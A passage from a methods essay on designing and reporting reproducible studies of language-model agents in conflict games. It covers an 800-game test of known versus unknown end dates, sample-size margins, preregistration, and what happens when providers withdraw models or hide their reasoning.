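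| Settings, including temperature and reasoning effort | Mistaking a difference in settings for a difference between models |
| Kind of transcript | Comparing one model's own reasoning with a company's summary of another's |
| Order of reason and action in the reply | Saying that a reason led to a choice that came before it |
| Every run, with raw replies, chosen and executed actions, and discarded replies | Quoting untypical passages, or treating the software's accidents as decisions |
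| Codebook, instructions to the coders and a table of their answers | Counting different things under one label |
| The claim, written down before the runs | Presenting evidence about a model as evidence about people, or choosing a hypothesis to fit the results |

Readers need the prompts to make the comparison in "Finding out how much of a transcript comes from the prompt", and the model version to run the checks in "Finding out whether the model has already read the study or the theory". The kind of transcript, and whether the reasoning or the choice comes first in the reply, determine which experiments in "Testing whether the stated reasons led to the choice" are possible. With the raw runs and the codebook, readers can repeat the counts in "Coding and counting what the transcripts say".

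Where authors put this information also matters, since Downes and colleagues found that readers can miss an instruction that is in the paper. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) has a checklist that separates requirements from recommendations and marks some items as belonging in the paper or the supplementary material. Social scientists could copy that arrangement.

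*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* comes with a ledger that lists the file, column and calculation behind every number in the article, one row per number. A similar ledger would probably have exposed Payne's inconsistent figures for comebacks.

When judging a finished paper, it helps to read the claim first, because it determines which other items matter. Readers can use the prompts, model version, settings and runs to assess a claim that a model attacked in most games, but they need the whole table to assess a claim about why it attacked. A reviewer can then try to write out the exact text that one agent received on its second turn. If the published material doesn't allow this, nobody else can rerun the study, and the reviewer can ask for what is missing.

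### An 800-game test of a known end date

Chupilkin's finding that a known end date brings more wars than an unknown one rests on one wording and one story. A follow-up could vary both:

> 2 horizons × 5 paraphrases × 2 stories × 4 models × 10 runs = 800 games

The familiar story keeps Chupilkin's ATTACK and DO_NOTHING. The disguised one has the same rules and the same ranking of outcomes, and might begin:

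> You and another trader share a locked storeroom.
> Each evening you each choose K (leave the lock alone) or P (change the lock).
> You cannot see the other trader's choice. If anyone chooses P, the arrangement ends.

The two horizon conditions differ only in one sentence of the prompt, which says either that the number of evenings is unknown or that there will be exactly ten. The model gives its reason before its action and doesn't see its earlier reasons. The disguise also helps meet the requirement in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) that agents should not know which experiment they are in. The researcher deliberately breaks that requirement with the familiar story to see what difference it makes.

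Two agents choosing for up to ten periods make at most 20 calls per game, or 16,000 in total. If the agents attack as early as Chupilkin's did, about 5,500 calls will be enough. A short pilot is worthwhile because some models already attack so often that a known end could hardly raise the rate. GPT-5, for example, attacked in nearly all of Chupilkin's games with an unknown end.

Each model plays 50 games per horizon in each story. When about half of the games end in an attack, chance alone can produce a difference between two such groups of up to about 20 points:

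> 1.96 × √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) ≈ 0.20

Ten runs of one wording give a much less precise estimate, since 5 attacks in 10 games is compatible with a true rate from 24 to 76 percent. For single wordings, the researcher should therefore look only at the direction of the change.

The researcher writes down the rules for interpreting the results before the first run. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) provides software for this. The software's study file lists the question, hypotheses and predictions before the runs and links each result to its settings and logs. A dated text file would also be enough for recording the rules.

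A claim about a model holds only if the known end raises that model's attack rate by at least 20 percentage points in both stories, and the rate rises in at least four of the five wordings of each story.

A claim about the theory requires that every model with room to rise meet that standard, and that the effect disappear when the theory says it should. Testing the second condition takes another 400 games, in which the traders have the disguised story but mutual peace ranks above a successful attack, so the end date should stop mattering. If it does stop mattering, the result supports the claim that a known end undermines cooperation between agents who follow their payoffs, but it doesn't show that the models worked out the argument without having read it.

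The 800 games cannot support a claim about people, because no people take part. Two hundred people playing one story in pairs would give 50 games per horizon, enough to measure the human effect with the same 20-point margin. The researcher would also have to decide beforehand how close the models' effect must be to the human one.

If a model attacks in nearly every game regardless of the horizon, or if the rise in attacks depends on one or two wordings, the results don't support a general claim about the effect of the end date.

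In the invented results below, each pair of figures gives the percentage of games that ended in an attack, first for games with an unknown end and then for games with a known one.

| Model | Familiar story | Disguised story | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 → 90 | 36 → 84 | Supports a claim about A, if the wordings agree |
| B | 20 → 96 | 22 → 26 | The end date matters only in the familiar story |
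| C | 96 → 100 | 98 → 100 | No room for an effect |
| D | 10 → 44 | 12 → 46 | No general claim, because the whole rise comes from two wordings |

Averaged over all 800 games, the attack rate rises from 42 to 73 percent. A paper that reported only this average could claim that known end dates cause conflict among language models, although only model A meets the standard. The results don't support the theory either, since the attack rates of models B and D had room to rise, but neither model met the standard.

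The transcripts are most useful for model B. If its reasons cite backward induction in most games with the familiar story and hardly ever in the disguised one, it probably recognised a textbook problem. If they never cite it, words such as "attack" may have affected the model in some other way. Coding the 1,600 reasons from the first period of the 800 games would show which considerations go with attacks. To find out whether the reasons affected the choices, the researcher would still have to edit some reasons and rerun the choices.

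Model D's results suggest that the 800 games would be better used to test ten wordings with five runs each, which would show more clearly how much the effect depends on wording.

### When a company withdraws the model

Companies can change or withdraw a commercial model at any time. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) lists model identifiers and access dates in its completed GUIDE-LLM checklist, but warns that the names used to request the models may change over time. Some companies also return a code that identifies the system build behind a model's name. None of the 28 papers that Downes and colleagues reviewed reported such a code.

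Once a model is no longer available, other researchers can still recode the saved transcripts, recount the results and look for quotations taken out of context, but they can't reword a prompt or edit a reason to see what the same model would have done. The original researchers therefore have to run those tests while they still have access to the model. This matters especially when a study uses a preview release, as Payne's did with Gemini 3 Flash.

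Replicating the study with a newer model tests something different from rerunning it with the original model. If the newer model doesn't attack when it knows the end date, the original finding may have been a fluke, or the two models may differ. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether the rate changed. If the original rate was 7 out of 20, a replication that finds 4 or 11 out of 20 is compatible with no change.

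Hidden reasoning tokens are a problem even while a model is available. A researcher who has only the provider's summary can't check it against the original reasoning, and if the provider changes how it writes summaries, the same reasoning could produce a different transcript next year. With only a summary, Kim and Boggust's record of scenario, reasoning and action is incomplete. The researcher can save the summary and label it as one, but no one can later recover the missing reasoning.

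Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. A researcher can archive the model's files and read all its reasoning tokens, then edit those tokens and rerun the choice years later. The archive should also record the software and the numerical precision, since people often run these models in compressed versions that may answer differently. But a study that makes claims about GPT-5.2 can't use an open-weight model in its place, and a reproducible result may still be wrong about people.

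A good compromise for the 800-game design is to make one of the four models open-weight. Anyone could then rerun its 200 games, even after the companies replaced the other three. If a later team got the same results with the open model but different ones with a commercial model, it could be fairly confident that the commercial model had changed. If the open model's results also differed, the team should first look for a mistake in its own reconstruction.
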